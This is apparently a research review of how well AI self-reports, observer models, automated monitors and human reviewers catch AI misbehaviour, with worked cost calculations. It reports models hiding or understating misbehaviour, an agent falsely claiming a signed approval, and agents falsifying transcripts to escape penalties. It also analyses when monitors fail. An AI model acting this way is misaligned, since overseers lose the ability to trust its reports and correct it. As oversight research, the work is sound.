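The label in this test was whether the model had received a hidden objective. The model achieved that objective in 45% to 100% of runs, depending on the task, so an overseer has to investigate further to learn whether any damage occurred. The training also did not make the model less likely to pursue the objective, so its benefit depends entirely on what the overseer does with the admission, which the study did not measure.

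Confessions can also be false. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) found that confession rates in 14 models with implanted quirks varied greatly with the quirk and the question. A control model with none of the quirks produced a specific, alarming confession, and the question largely determined its details.

### Tools for flagging misbehaviour during a task

Golchin and Wetter tested whether models would report themselves without special training. They gave four models one tool that opened the session to a human monitor and another that opened it to an AI monitor. To call either tool, the model had to state the type of misbehaviour and its severity, and quote the evidence. Two other tools switched the monitors off for the rest of the run.

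The 150 test cases were designed to elicit sycophancy, reward hacking or bias from the models. Many paired a maths or science problem with a hint about the answer. GPT-5 read each run in full and judged whether the model had misbehaved. Golchin and Wetter then compared the number of reports with the number of runs GPT-5 flagged.

When calling the tools was optional, the number of reports averaged about 16% of the number of flagged runs. This rose to 87% when the instructions required at least one call, and to 147% when they tied the model's evaluation to making one. A figure above 100% must include repeated calls or reports of runs that GPT-5 considered clean, so it is safest to treat the 16% as an upper limit on recall.

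The paper also claims that models never report high-severity misbehaviour, but its appendix qualifies this. Across all conditions, the models reported 478 cases that GPT-5 rated as medium or high, and they labelled 474 of them low. An overseer who opened only reports marked "high" would miss all 478 cases, although reading every report would reveal them. The paper rates misbehaviour as "high" when it shaped the answer and the model acted on it. A wrong answer to a maths problem can qualify, so we can learn little from this result about actions that do serious damage.

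Most models preferred the AI monitor to the human one. When Golchin and Wetter offered a junior, a senior and a lead reviewer, models almost never called the lead. They conclude that models choose the most lenient monitor. But a model might also avoid the lead because it considers a case too trivial for a senior person, even though the tool descriptions did not mention anyone's workload.

Golchin and Wetter attribute the low reporting rate to unwillingness, since these models are proficient with tools. But a model may not know that a hint changed its answer. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), fine-tuning raised a model's compliance with a set of constraints from 4% to 90%, while its score for listing those constraints fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. The model retained some access to the constraints, since its other statements about its behaviour were still more accurate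 than a probe.

No overseer made any decisions in the experiment. The calls did not interrupt the run, and the model received only a confirmation. However, Golchin and Wetter cite an earlier study in which agents trained to report their own scheming left less of it undetected than comparable outside monitors did.

### An observer with the assistant's weights

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* adds a new role to Qwen3.6-27B, the observer, which reports on the assistant's work by answering questions about it. The observer uses the same weights as the assistant, so it has access to the computation behind the assistant's replies. In one example, the assistant falsely claimed to have run code and repeated the claim when the user asked. The observer identified the claim as false.

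The researchers first trained the observer on about 50,000 questions with known answers. Half required it to predict the assistant's response, and half were about a trait that a hidden instruction had given the assistant. Further training kept the assistant's own behaviour close to the original. The next table gives the mean AUROC on five tests, including tests for sycophancy, lying and reward hacking.

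| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant trained for general honesty | 0.864 |
| Outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle (a model that describes internal activations in words) | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant | 0.776 |

These scores are for answers without reasoning. When the observer reasoned first, it scored 0.823, about the same as an outside monitor that also reasoned (0.822).

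Two larger outside models trained on the observer's questions scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which the paper presents as evidence that sharing weights helps. But an outside model without that training scored 0.828, so it is a better comparison. The observer still beats it by a substantial 0.079.

The tests were mostly balanced even where the behaviour was rare. The procedure for collecting lies produced 73 lies and 3,983 honest answers, and the test used 73 of each. At a 10% false-positive rate, an observer would raise about 7 false alarms on the test set but 398 on all the answers collected.

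One test comes close to measuring a decision. For each of 40 steps proposed by a coding agent, half of them reward hacks, the observer chose whether to allow the step, allow it with a note, pause for human review or block it. The researchers added the probabilities of pausing and blocking and calculated an AUROC from the sum. Nobody actually paused or blocked a step, and the score does not account for the harm of interrupting honest work, so this study did not measure an overseer's decision either.

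### How truthful reports can reduce the number of bad runs caught

Better reports may not lead to better outcomes, because they can change how carefully the overseer checks everything else. Suppose 200 of a company's 10,000 runs are bad. The overseer reviews a random 30% and recognises every bad run among them, which catches 60. The model then begins to report 40 of the 200 bad runs, with no false reports. The overseer opens all 40 and also reviews some share of the other 9,960 runs, 160 of which are bad.

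| Policy | Reviews | Bad runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| No self-reports, review 30% | 3,000 | 60 |
| Self-reports, review 10% of the rest | 1,036 | 56 |
| Self-reports, review 12.5% of the rest | 1,285 | 60 |
| Self-reports, review 30% of the rest | 3,028 | 88 |

If the overseer finds the lack of other reports reassuring and reviews only 10% of the remaining runs, the company catches four fewer bad runs than before. The reports have 100% precision, no false positives and a positive net benefit at every threshold, but none of these measures includes what happens to the runs without a report.

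Let $B$ be the number of bad runs, $s$ the share that the model reports, and $r_0$ and $r_1$ the review rates before and after. The number of bad runs caught changes by

$$B\big[s(1-r_0)-(1-s)(r_0-r_1)\big].$$

The first term is the gain from reported runs that random review would have missed. In the example it is 28, because random review would have caught 12 of the 40 reported runs. The second term is the loss from reviewing fewer unreported runs, which is 32 in the example. The two terms are equal when $r_1=(r_0-s)/(1-s)$, which is 12.5% here. If the model reported 30% or more of the bad runs, the overseer could stop reviewing unreported runs without catching fewer bad runs in total.

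The overseer misses four more bad runs but saves 1,964 reviews, or 491 reviews per extra miss. The change therefore does net harm only if catching a bad run is worth more than 491 reviews, which would take about 18 working weeks at 90 minutes each. That much work might be justified to catch a leak of customer data, but hardly to catch a misleading summary.

The overseer should also compare the new policy with the best use of the reports. Reviewing 30% of the unreported runs instead of 10% takes 1,992 more reviews and catches 32 more bad runs, or about 62 reviews per extra catch. If a catch is worth 200 reviews to the overseer, the self-reports still help, but reviewing only 10% of the unreported runs loses part of the attainable value. If a catch is worth more than 491 reviews, the realised value is negative even though the attainable value is positive.

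The fall in the review rate to 10% is an assumption. A company could measure the real change by hiding self-reports from overseers for a random half of its runs, as was done with alerts in the kidney trial.

### What to infer from silence

Bayes' rule determines how reassuring the absence of a report should be. If $\pi$ is the base rate, $s$ the share of bad runs that the model reports and $f$ the share of good runs that it wrongly reports, then

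$$P(\text{bad}\mid\text{no report})=\frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s)+(1-\pi)(1-f)}.$$

In the example, the risk falls by only a fifth, from 2% to 1.6%, but the overseer cuts the review rate by two thirds. Silence would reduce the risk by two thirds only if the model reported about 67% of its bad runs.

The calculation requires a value for $s$, which can change without any visible change in the model's ability. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles 20 times with the same procedure, rewarding it only for correct solutions. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. Ten runs that continued from the same state, saved halfway through training, still ended with admission rates between 11% and 88%.

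If 60% of attempts fail and the model never admits failure after a success, an answer without an admission is wrong 13% of the time at the highest admission rate and 53% of the time at the lowest. An overseer who learned to trust such answers from one version of the model could be badly mistaken about the next version's. The main experiment used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but admission rates also varied widely across eight retrainings of a model with 32 billion.

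Reporting rates also differ between models. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 open models office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule, such as by making a payment without a required signature. In one condition, the agent received instructions and automatic messages to keep going until the task was done. An AI judge then classified the final reports from 178 runs in which the agent broke a rule.

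In 60 of the 178 runs, the agent falsely reported that it had complied. It disclosed the violation in 67, sometimes with a justification. In another 49, it described the action without calling it a violation, so an overseer who knew the rule could still have noticed the violation. The six models with the most violations disclosed them in 24 of 119 runs, and the other six did so in 43 of 59.

The next table covers rules placed in an internal document. It combines two models' violation rates with their disclosure rates in the judged sample (3 of 20 and 8 of 13). The samples are small, so the figures are rough.

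| Model | Violations per 100 tasks | Disclosed violations per 100 tasks | Violation rate when the agent discloses nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 90 | 13 | 88% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14 | 9 | 6% |

A company that compared these models by the number of violations they disclosed would see only a modest difference. The agents were writing ordinary summaries of finished work and had not been trained to confess, so such training might narrow the gap.

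### Penalties, rewards and retraining

An estimate of $s$ also becomes unreliable if reports begin to have consequences for the model. Suppose a system acts to minimise its expected penalty. Reporting a bad run brings a penalty $c$, while concealing one brings a larger penalty $C$ if a review finds it. With a review rate $r$ for unreported runs, the system does better to report only if

$$c<rC.$$

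At a review rate of 30%, the model does better by reporting if the penalty for reporting is less than 30% of the penalty for concealment. If the overseer cuts the review rate to 10%, that threshold falls to 10%. Reviewing fewer runs when the model reports nothing can therefore remove its incentive to report. If the model in the example stopped reporting and the overseer still reviewed only 10% of runs, the company would catch 20 bad runs instead of 60.

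Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, treat monitoring as a similar deterrence problem. In their framework, stronger penalties can deter misbehaviour but also reduce the pressure to audit, presumably because each check uses resources and there is less misbehaviour to find.

Current models may not calculate penalties in this way, but training can have the same effect. If developers lower the reward for runs in which the model reports misbehaviour, the model can recover the reward by misbehaving less or by reporting less. Suppose reports fall from 40 to 20 after retraining. If misbehaviour has halved, the risk in an unreported run is 0.8%, and reviewing a random 30% of those runs would find about 24 bad ones. If the model misbehaves as much as before but reports it half as often, the risk is 1.8% and the review would find about 54. The number of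 reports is the same in both cases, so the company needs to keep reviewing some runs at random to find out which has happened.

Developers can also discourage reports by accident. An admission of failure appears in a failed answer, so training that penalises the whole answer penalises the admission too. Feng and colleagues found this effect in all 517 relevant groups of answers they examined. In a pilot with three pairs of training runs, exempting the admission from the penalty raised disclosure by 19 percentage points on average. Larger follow-ups did not show that the exemption made disclosure reliably more consistent between retrainings.

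The attack on Hugging Face shows that agents may falsify their transcripts when they expect a penalty. According to METR, many of OpenAI's agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. They did extensive research on how to falsify or delete the transcripts, and about 7% of those METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all on a small scale. METR understands that the scorer did not make this check, so the belief alone was enough to prompt this behavior.

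Rewarding a model simply for reporting can instead produce too many minor reports. When Golchin and Wetter made a model's evaluation depend on calling a reporting tool, almost all the extra reports were of cases the model rated low-severity. A better reward would depend on whether the report is accurate, including when the model correctly reports nothing, and would leave the reward for the task unchanged. This is easier with a separate observer, which developers can train for accuracy alone. The paper on the observer still advises against training the assistant on the observer's reports, because the assistant could learn to evade it.

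### Inside knowledge and the worst cases

The case for self-reports is strongest when the log contains no sign of the problem. In the observer's test for sycophancy, the assistant often gave a one-word verdict on someone's behaviour after the user had stated an opinion. The transcript did not show whether the assistant would have answered differently without that opinion. The observer's lead over other methods was among its largest on this test. Li, Phuong and Tan likewise obtained admissions in tasks where an outside monitor detected almost nothing, although they had chosen those tasks because they are difficult for such monitors.

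Truthful reports also make reviewers much more efficient. In the example, reviewers find 40 bad runs by checking 40 reported runs, but they would need to check 2,000 randomly chosen runs to find as many.

The main argument against relying on self-reports is that the model may leave out its worst behaviour. A model that deliberately deceives its overseer has no reason to be honest in its report, and it may falsify other records too. One agent in *Unfinished-Bench* submitted a regulatory return without the finance chief's signature. It had entered a note claiming that he had approved the return by email, and its final report presented the approval as fact.

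There is still little evidence that this is a general pattern. Golchin and Wetter's models understated severity in the cases they reported, and Lee and colleagues found that models that broke more rules disclosed less. Neither result shows that a given model conceals its most harmful actions more often than its minor ones.

If it does, the change looks much worse in the example. Suppose 20 of the 200 bad runs are severe, each does as much harm as 50 ordinary ones, and all 40 self-reports concern ordinary bad runs. The original 30% review catches 54 ordinary and 6 severe runs, worth 354 ordinary catches. With self-reports and a 10% review of the rest, the company still catches 54 ordinary runs but only 2 severe ones, worth 154. The change is now a net loss if catching an ordinary bad run is worth more than about 10 reviews, compared with 491 when all bad runs were equally harmful.

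In this case, the absence of a report is no reason for the overseer to worry less about severe runs, since they make up 20 in 9,960 unreported runs, very slightly more than the 20 in 10,000 among all runs. To prevent as much harm as before, the overseer would have to review about 27.5% of the unreported runs. If the overseer kept the rate at 30%, the reports would still be worthwhile, raising the total from 354 to 382.

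## Human reviewers with and without a monitor

Testing whether reviewers check less when a model reports nothing requires an experiment with people. The same kind of experiment, with three arms, can measure the realised value of any monitor. In the first arm, reviewers judge cases on their own. In the second, a fixed rule converts the monitor's output into a decision, such as stopping every flagged run. In the third, reviewers see the monitor's output before they decide.

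### Three arms and what they compare

In an invented example, a company tests a monitor on 10,000 agent runs, 100 of them bad. Stopping a bad run prevents 100 units of harm, and stopping a good run wastes 10.

| Who decides | Bad runs stopped | Good runs stopped | Accuracy | Harm prevented minus waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (every run continues) | 0 | 0 | 99.0% | 0 |
| People alone | 60 | 140 | 98.2% | 4,600 |
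| Monitor alone | 70 | 230 | 97.4% | 4,700 |
| People with the monitor | 68 | 212 | 97.6% | 4,680 |

The monitor's realised value is the difference between how people perform with it and without it, which is 80 units before the cost of running it. The reviewers' contribution is the difference between people with the monitor and the monitor alone, which is −20 units, so the company would do slightly better to let the monitor decide and give the reviewers other work.

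Reviewers working alone are the right baseline because the company already has them and is deciding whether to give them a monitor. Letting every run continue is a poor baseline because reviewers with the monitor gain 4,680 units over it, but they would have gained 4,600 without the monitor, which adds only 80. Chance is an equally poor baseline because reviewers who beat a coin toss with a monitor may also have beaten it without one.

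Ranking the four policies by accuracy puts them in the wrong order, with doing nothing at the top. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines effective human oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that definition, too, the arms should be scored by cost.

The company should randomly assign reviewers, rather than individual cases, to the arms, because someone who has worked with the monitor for an hour may read the next log differently even if the monitor is off. Every arm should get the same cases, or cases drawn at random from the same pool, so that no arm gets easier ones.

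Testing reviewers at a realistic base rate requires a large number of reviews. In the table, the monitor raises the reviewers' recall from 60% to 68%. By the standard formula, a 90% chance of detecting that difference requires about 750 bad runs in each arm. If 1% of runs are bad, that means 75,000 reviews per arm, or nearly 19,000 hours at 15 minutes each. If half the runs are bad, 1,500 reviews per arm are enough, but people who find something wrong in every second log will soon start to expect it. A compromise is to plant a single bad case in a long session of ordinary ones.

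The kidney-alert trials had the first and third arms but not the second, since an alert can't treat a patient by itself.

### What an ideal user would gain

The three arms show how much a monitor helped, but not how much it could have. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses statistical decision theory to define good reliance on AI advice, with a rational decision maker as the standard. Applying this standard to the example requires knowing what the reviewers thought before they saw the monitor's output, so the next table divides the 10,000 runs by those initial judgments.

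| Monitor | Reviewer's first impression | Bad runs | Good runs | Gain from stopping them all | Share that reviewers with the monitor stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Suspicious | 40 | 60 | 3,400 | 100% |
| Alarm | Fine | 30 | 170 | 1,300 | 80% |
| No alarm | Suspicious | 20 | 80 | 1,200 | 20% |
| No alarm | Fine | 10 | 9,590 | −94,900 | 0% |

An ideal user stops every run in the first three rows and gains 5,900 units, which is 1,300 more than the reviewers gain without the monitor. This difference is the monitor's attainable value. The reviewers realise only 80 units of it, a shortfall of 1,220.

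One way to divide the shortfall is to look for information that the reviewers did not use in their decisions. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) uses this approach to examine whether people's and AI systems' decisions each contain information that the other does not use. In the example, reviewers let 40 runs continue despite an alarm because the log looked fine to them. Stopping those runs would gain 260 units, so the alarms contained information that the reviewers did not use.

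The other 960 units come from 80 runs that reviewers initially found suspicious but let through because the monitor didn't flag them. The reviewers did use the monitor's output here, but they gave it far too much weight, since one in five of those runs was bad.

Guo and colleagues instead divide the loss into the part due to following the AI too often or too rarely and the part due to failing to tell when to follow it. Reviewers' first impressions differ from the monitor's output on 300 runs. Reviewers follow the monitor in 240 of them, while an ideal user would follow it in 200. A reviewer who had to follow it 240 times, but could choose when, would stop all 200 runs with an alarm and let through 40 of the runs that looked suspicious but raised no alarm, for a gain of 5,420 units. Following the monitor too often therefore loses 480 units, and following it in the wrong cases loses another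 740.

The two losses need different remedies. Telling reviewers to trust the monitor less can recover at most the 480. To recover the rest, reviewers need some way to tell the monitor's good verdicts from its bad ones.

The benchmark can be too high or too low. It is too high when each group contains only a few cases, because the ideal user knows the exact number of bad runs in each group and so does better than any real person could. It can be too low when it is calculated from only two categories, "suspicious" and "fine", because a reviewer who has read a long log knows much more than that.

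### People who see an AI's verdict

The older evidence on combining people with AI was discouraging. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. Requiring the combination to match the better of the two is a stricter test than realised value. A monitor that lifts poor reviewers halfway to its own level fails this test, even though it improves their decisions.

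*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) reports something close to the three-arm experiment. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini models' answers to users was accurate. The monitor was an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence score. On its own, it judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. People recruited online judged 75.1% correctly, or 80.6% by majority vote.

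The AI fact-checker did much worse when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority answer from people was right 71.3% of the time. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

That is about 30 more correct verdicts, from about 1,540 human ratings. People gave 25 ratings an hour, so each extra correct verdict took about two hours of work. Whether that is a good use of time depends on how much harm each kind of wrong verdict does, but Jain and colleagues report only accuracy, which treats approving a false sentence and rejecting a true one as equally bad.

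In the next round, ten separate groups judged the harder, low-confidence sentences. One group had no assistance, and each of the others saw a different version of the fact-checker's output. The unassisted group was right on 69.3% of the sentences. The group that saw search results with selected quotations, but no verdict, was right on 73.3%, the only clear improvement.

Splitting the sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right shows why. When it was right, the quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, they did not reduce accuracy (64.0%, against 61.5% without them). Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right 84% to 86% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. These raters relied too much on the AI, even though the instructions warned them in several places that its output could be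 misleading.

When people with the quotations judged the low-confidence sentences and the AI judged the rest, accuracy reached 91.3%, better than either alone. Practice may explain part of the improvement over 89.3%, because the assisted ratings came from a later round that was open to earlier participants. In a still later round, unaided individuals judged 82.7% of all sentences correctly, up from 75.1%, and combining unaided people with the AI reached 90.3%. By then the quotations no longer helped. People had improved enough that showing them the same monitor's reasoning, verdict and confidence together made them significantly less accurate than working alone.

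Later attempts to combine people and AI on a wider range of tasks have done less well. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a gain of only 0.4 percentage points over AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the items, which left little room for improvement.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found more room for improvement but could not exploit it. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, many of them similar to monitoring tasks, such as judging whether an agent's plan is unsafe. Committees of three people were right on 62.5% of the questions and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 78.0%.

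Shi and colleagues tried two kinds of help. In one, people saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason. In the other, Google's Gemini broke the question into parts and filled in those it was confident about.

| Help | Accuracy overall | Accuracy where the AI alone was wrong | Change where the AI alone was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | +7.3 points |
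| Partial answers from Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | +11.5 points |

With Sonnet's candidates, people gave about 190 more right answers to questions Sonnet got right, and about 220 fewer right answers to questions it got wrong. A company that already has Sonnet's verdict gains nothing from the additional right answers. It employs reviewers to correct Sonnet's mistakes, and they would correct about 220 fewer.

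On one set of unsafe agent plans, people alone recognised 89.7% as unsafe. They recognised 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's, although they did better on safe plans with help. Suppose 1% of plans are unsafe and missing one is 100 times as bad as rejecting a safe plan. Sonnet's help would then do more harm than good unless it reduced the share of safe plans that people reject by more than about 8.6 percentage points.

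The help may not have caused all of these differences. Shi and colleagues call the comparisons observational. Also, the two assistants could not search the web, while the models answering alone could for two sets of factual questions. On one of those sets, accuracy with Sonnet's candidates fell by 26 points.

They also tried to send each question to either people or the AI, whichever was more likely to be right. Across 260 combinations of task, confidence signal and reviewers, even the routing rules that did best on the test data averaged 0.3 points below the better of people and AI. The DeepMind method worked because the fact-checker's confidence showed where people would do better, and a company can't assume that its own monitor's confidence will do the same.

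### Reviewers with no monitor

Other experiments have no monitor and show what reviewers find when nothing points to the problem, as in the first of the three arms. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a silent defect, which the automatic checks did not detect. In the remaining two, the defect made the checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality.

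Reviewers fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 they did not fix, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company that asked for a second opinion only when the first reviewer felt unsure would therefore miss most of those 43 defects.

The participants still went beyond the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 of those the extra checking was generic, such as running the supplied example again. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't realise what it meant. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

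Passing checks resemble a monitor that raises no alarm. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, some of whom treat passing tests as a guarantee that code is correct. Both studies fit the idea that people search less when no alarm sounds, as the overseer did after a silent self-report in the previous section's example. But every participant in the Python experiment had the checks, so the results don't show how many defects participants would have found without the checks.

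A visible failure may briefly make people more careful, but the evidence is weak. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and overall, participants fixed about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%).

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new way to display an agent's log. Twelve employees of a technology company judged whether a web-browsing agent's answers were correct. Half of the answers were wrong. The ordinary display showed them the agent's steps and screenshots. The new one added a list of the task's requirements, each marked as met, unknown or contradicted, and a list of the agent's assumptions. The researchers wrote both lists by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement that the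 agent falsely claimed to have met still got a green tick.

Accuracy rose from 72.9% with the old display to 77.1% with the new one, or from 35 to 37 right verdicts out of 48. The reported averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The two additional right verdicts were on correct answers, so recall did not change. Participants found errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 with the old display. The sample is very small, but a display that makes people more confident when they miss an error could easily do harm if it discourages them from checking again.

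### Approving commands in Claude Code

The value of a monitor depends on how carefully people reviewed before they had it. Anthropic's figures for its coding agent, Claude Code, illustrate this. Claude Code used to ask users to approve risky actions one at a time. In auto mode, the classifier described in the section on permission checks makes those decisions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. In each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. The classifier then judged the same commands.

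| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89%. Testers blocked about 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. If they had reviewed everything the classifier allowed, with the same care, they would have stopped six more dangerous commands than the classifier alone.

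The next table shows what switching to the classifier would change for four kinds of user. The last row is an assumption, and the others use Anthropic's figures.

| Earlier habit | Dangerous commands stopped before, per 1,000 | Stopped by the classifier | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips all approvals | 0 | 890 | +890 |
| Like testers after 50 or more requests | 50 | 890 | +840 |
| Like the average tester | 136 | 890 | +754 |
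| Reads every command and catches 95% | 950 | 890 | −60 |

With the same recall, the classifier is a great improvement for the first three and a loss for the fourth. Anthropic's earlier account of building auto mode similarly describes the classifier's 17% miss rate on real cases as a substantial improvement for people who had turned approvals off, but "arguably a regression" for those who approved every action carefully. The first group is large, since a quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips approvals.

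A careful user could also keep reviewing the commands the classifier allows. On their own, they miss 50 dangerous commands per 1,000. The classifier lets 110 through, so the user does better with it if they catch more than 60 of those, or about 55%. If the classifier's approval made them less careful and they caught fewer than 60, they would be safer without it. Nobody has measured this, because the experiment had no arm in which people saw the classifier's verdict.

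Anthropic was also testing its own product, which is another reason for caution. The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code, so they may have been less careful. The experiment counted only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often people or the classifier blocked harmless ones. In real use, people reject about 3% of requests, while the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions in the earlier test. These figures come from different sets of actions, and some of the rejections were surely justified, but they don't suggest that the classifier interrupts more legitimate work than people do.

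Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves and the comparison leaves out unflagged sessions.

### Ignored alarms and tired reviewers

An approval request is like an alarm with very low precision, and Claude Code's users approve 97% of them. Most of those approvals are right because most commands are harmless, but the planted commands show that people also approve dangerous ones. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous and a user catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones, the user answers about 74,000 requests for each dangerous command stopped, which takes about 100 hours at five seconds per request.

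Reviewers catch less as they tire. Testers blocked about 17% of the planted commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, because the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Users do push back when they have more to judge, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. People may think harder about fewer, larger decisions, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

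Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer whose attention runs out. In the model, sending the reviewer more actions improves oversight up to a point, then makes it worse. An attacker can exploit this by flooding the reviewer with requests. Turan uses no data from real reviewers and presents the results as a reason to collect some.

People can also disregard a monitor that is right. In the DeepMind experiment, raters who saw a correct verdict with all the evidence and reasoning behind it still gave the wrong answer about 14% of the time. This was the lowest such error rate among the ten groups, but the same group also over-relied the most on wrong verdicts. Making alarms more persuasive is therefore a poor remedy unless the monitor is nearly always right.

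### Changes to the review process

Besides showing quotations without a verdict, researchers have tested several other changes, with modest results:

- **Opposing arguments.** One of the DeepMind groups saw an AI output that argued for "accurate" and another that argued for "inaccurate". This avoided over-reliance, but raters did no better than those who worked alone.
- **Alternatives without a ranking.** Shi and colleagues showed Sonnet's candidate answers in random order and hid its confidence. When its preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, people who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time on questions about deception.
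- **Feedback.** Dissanayake and colleagues told participants halfway through which of their solutions had failed. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Everyone got the feedback, so practice may explain part of the rise, and one participant reported looking for traps afterwards.
- **A judgement before the advice.** Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had to commit to an answer before seeing it. This also records the first impression that the ideal-user calculation needs.

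Other proposals have not yet been tested. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum workload for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. The paper also recommends planting known errors among the requests to measure how many of the errors reviewers catch.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) similarly proposes measuring, across a whole company, the share of planted flaws that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers, and the time from an agent's action to the repair. Counting both stages matters because less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety reviewers, so people never see most of the flaws that the monitors miss.

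Planted flaws measure recall with the monitor in place, but the company also needs a group of reviewers who work without the monitor to measure its realised value. A test large enough to detect the difference in the first example would need about 1,500 planted cases. If 30 reviewers each got one a day, the test would take 50 working days. At 15 minutes per log, about one log in 30 would be planted. That is still well above the real base rate in most companies, but much closer to it than one in two.

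## Test attacks on company monitoring: from detection rate to net benefit

Planted flaws can test human reviewers, who are only the last stage of a longer process. At the largest AI companies, automated monitors first read transcripts of the companies' own agents, and people see a tiny part of what the monitors flag. The companies check these monitors with test attacks. They construct transcripts containing harmful actions that a misaligned agent (one with aims its developers did not intend) might take, and measure the share that the monitor flags. This is a form of red-team evaluation, in which people or models deliberately produce bad behaviour to see whether safeguards catch it.

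The resulting flag rate measures recall on attacks that the company made itself. Calculating net benefit requires several more numbers, and the companies publish few of them.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

In its 2026 paper *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, reviewed how companies assess offline monitoring, in which a monitor reads a transcript after the agent has acted. The centre found public information from only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, and concluded that outsiders could not judge how effective either company's system was overall.

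Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag test attacks, but not how often those attacks reach a human reviewer. The two rates can differ because later filters can discard a flagged transcript. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people review about 50 (Help Net Security reported about 30 summaries). If each review covers one flag, the filters have to remove about 99.95% of flags without discarding the attacks among them. Anthropic says it did not extensively test the summarising and human-review steps.

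OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. GovAI objects that this means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. The test is also weak because people had already found all of these cases. A monitor that flagged only these transcripts would have perfect recall on the test but would add nothing except perhaps speed.

GovAI recommends that companies report four figures:

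1. the share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment
2. the share of test attacks that reach human review
3. the share of those that reviewers escalate
4. the time between an attack and its detection

Its fifth recommendation is to make test attacks resemble real ones, since the second and third figures mean little otherwise.

Several disclosures from the second half of 2026 concern the first figure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* states that the company extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents. An online commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), adds that Anthropic runs two offline monitors and samples different kinds of traffic at different rates. OpenAI monitors all internal runs in which GPT-6 Astra uses tools, including training and evaluations. When it released the model in September,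 it extended similar monitoring to all tool-using runs by outside customers. OpenAI says this has a "significant compute cost" but does not quantify it.

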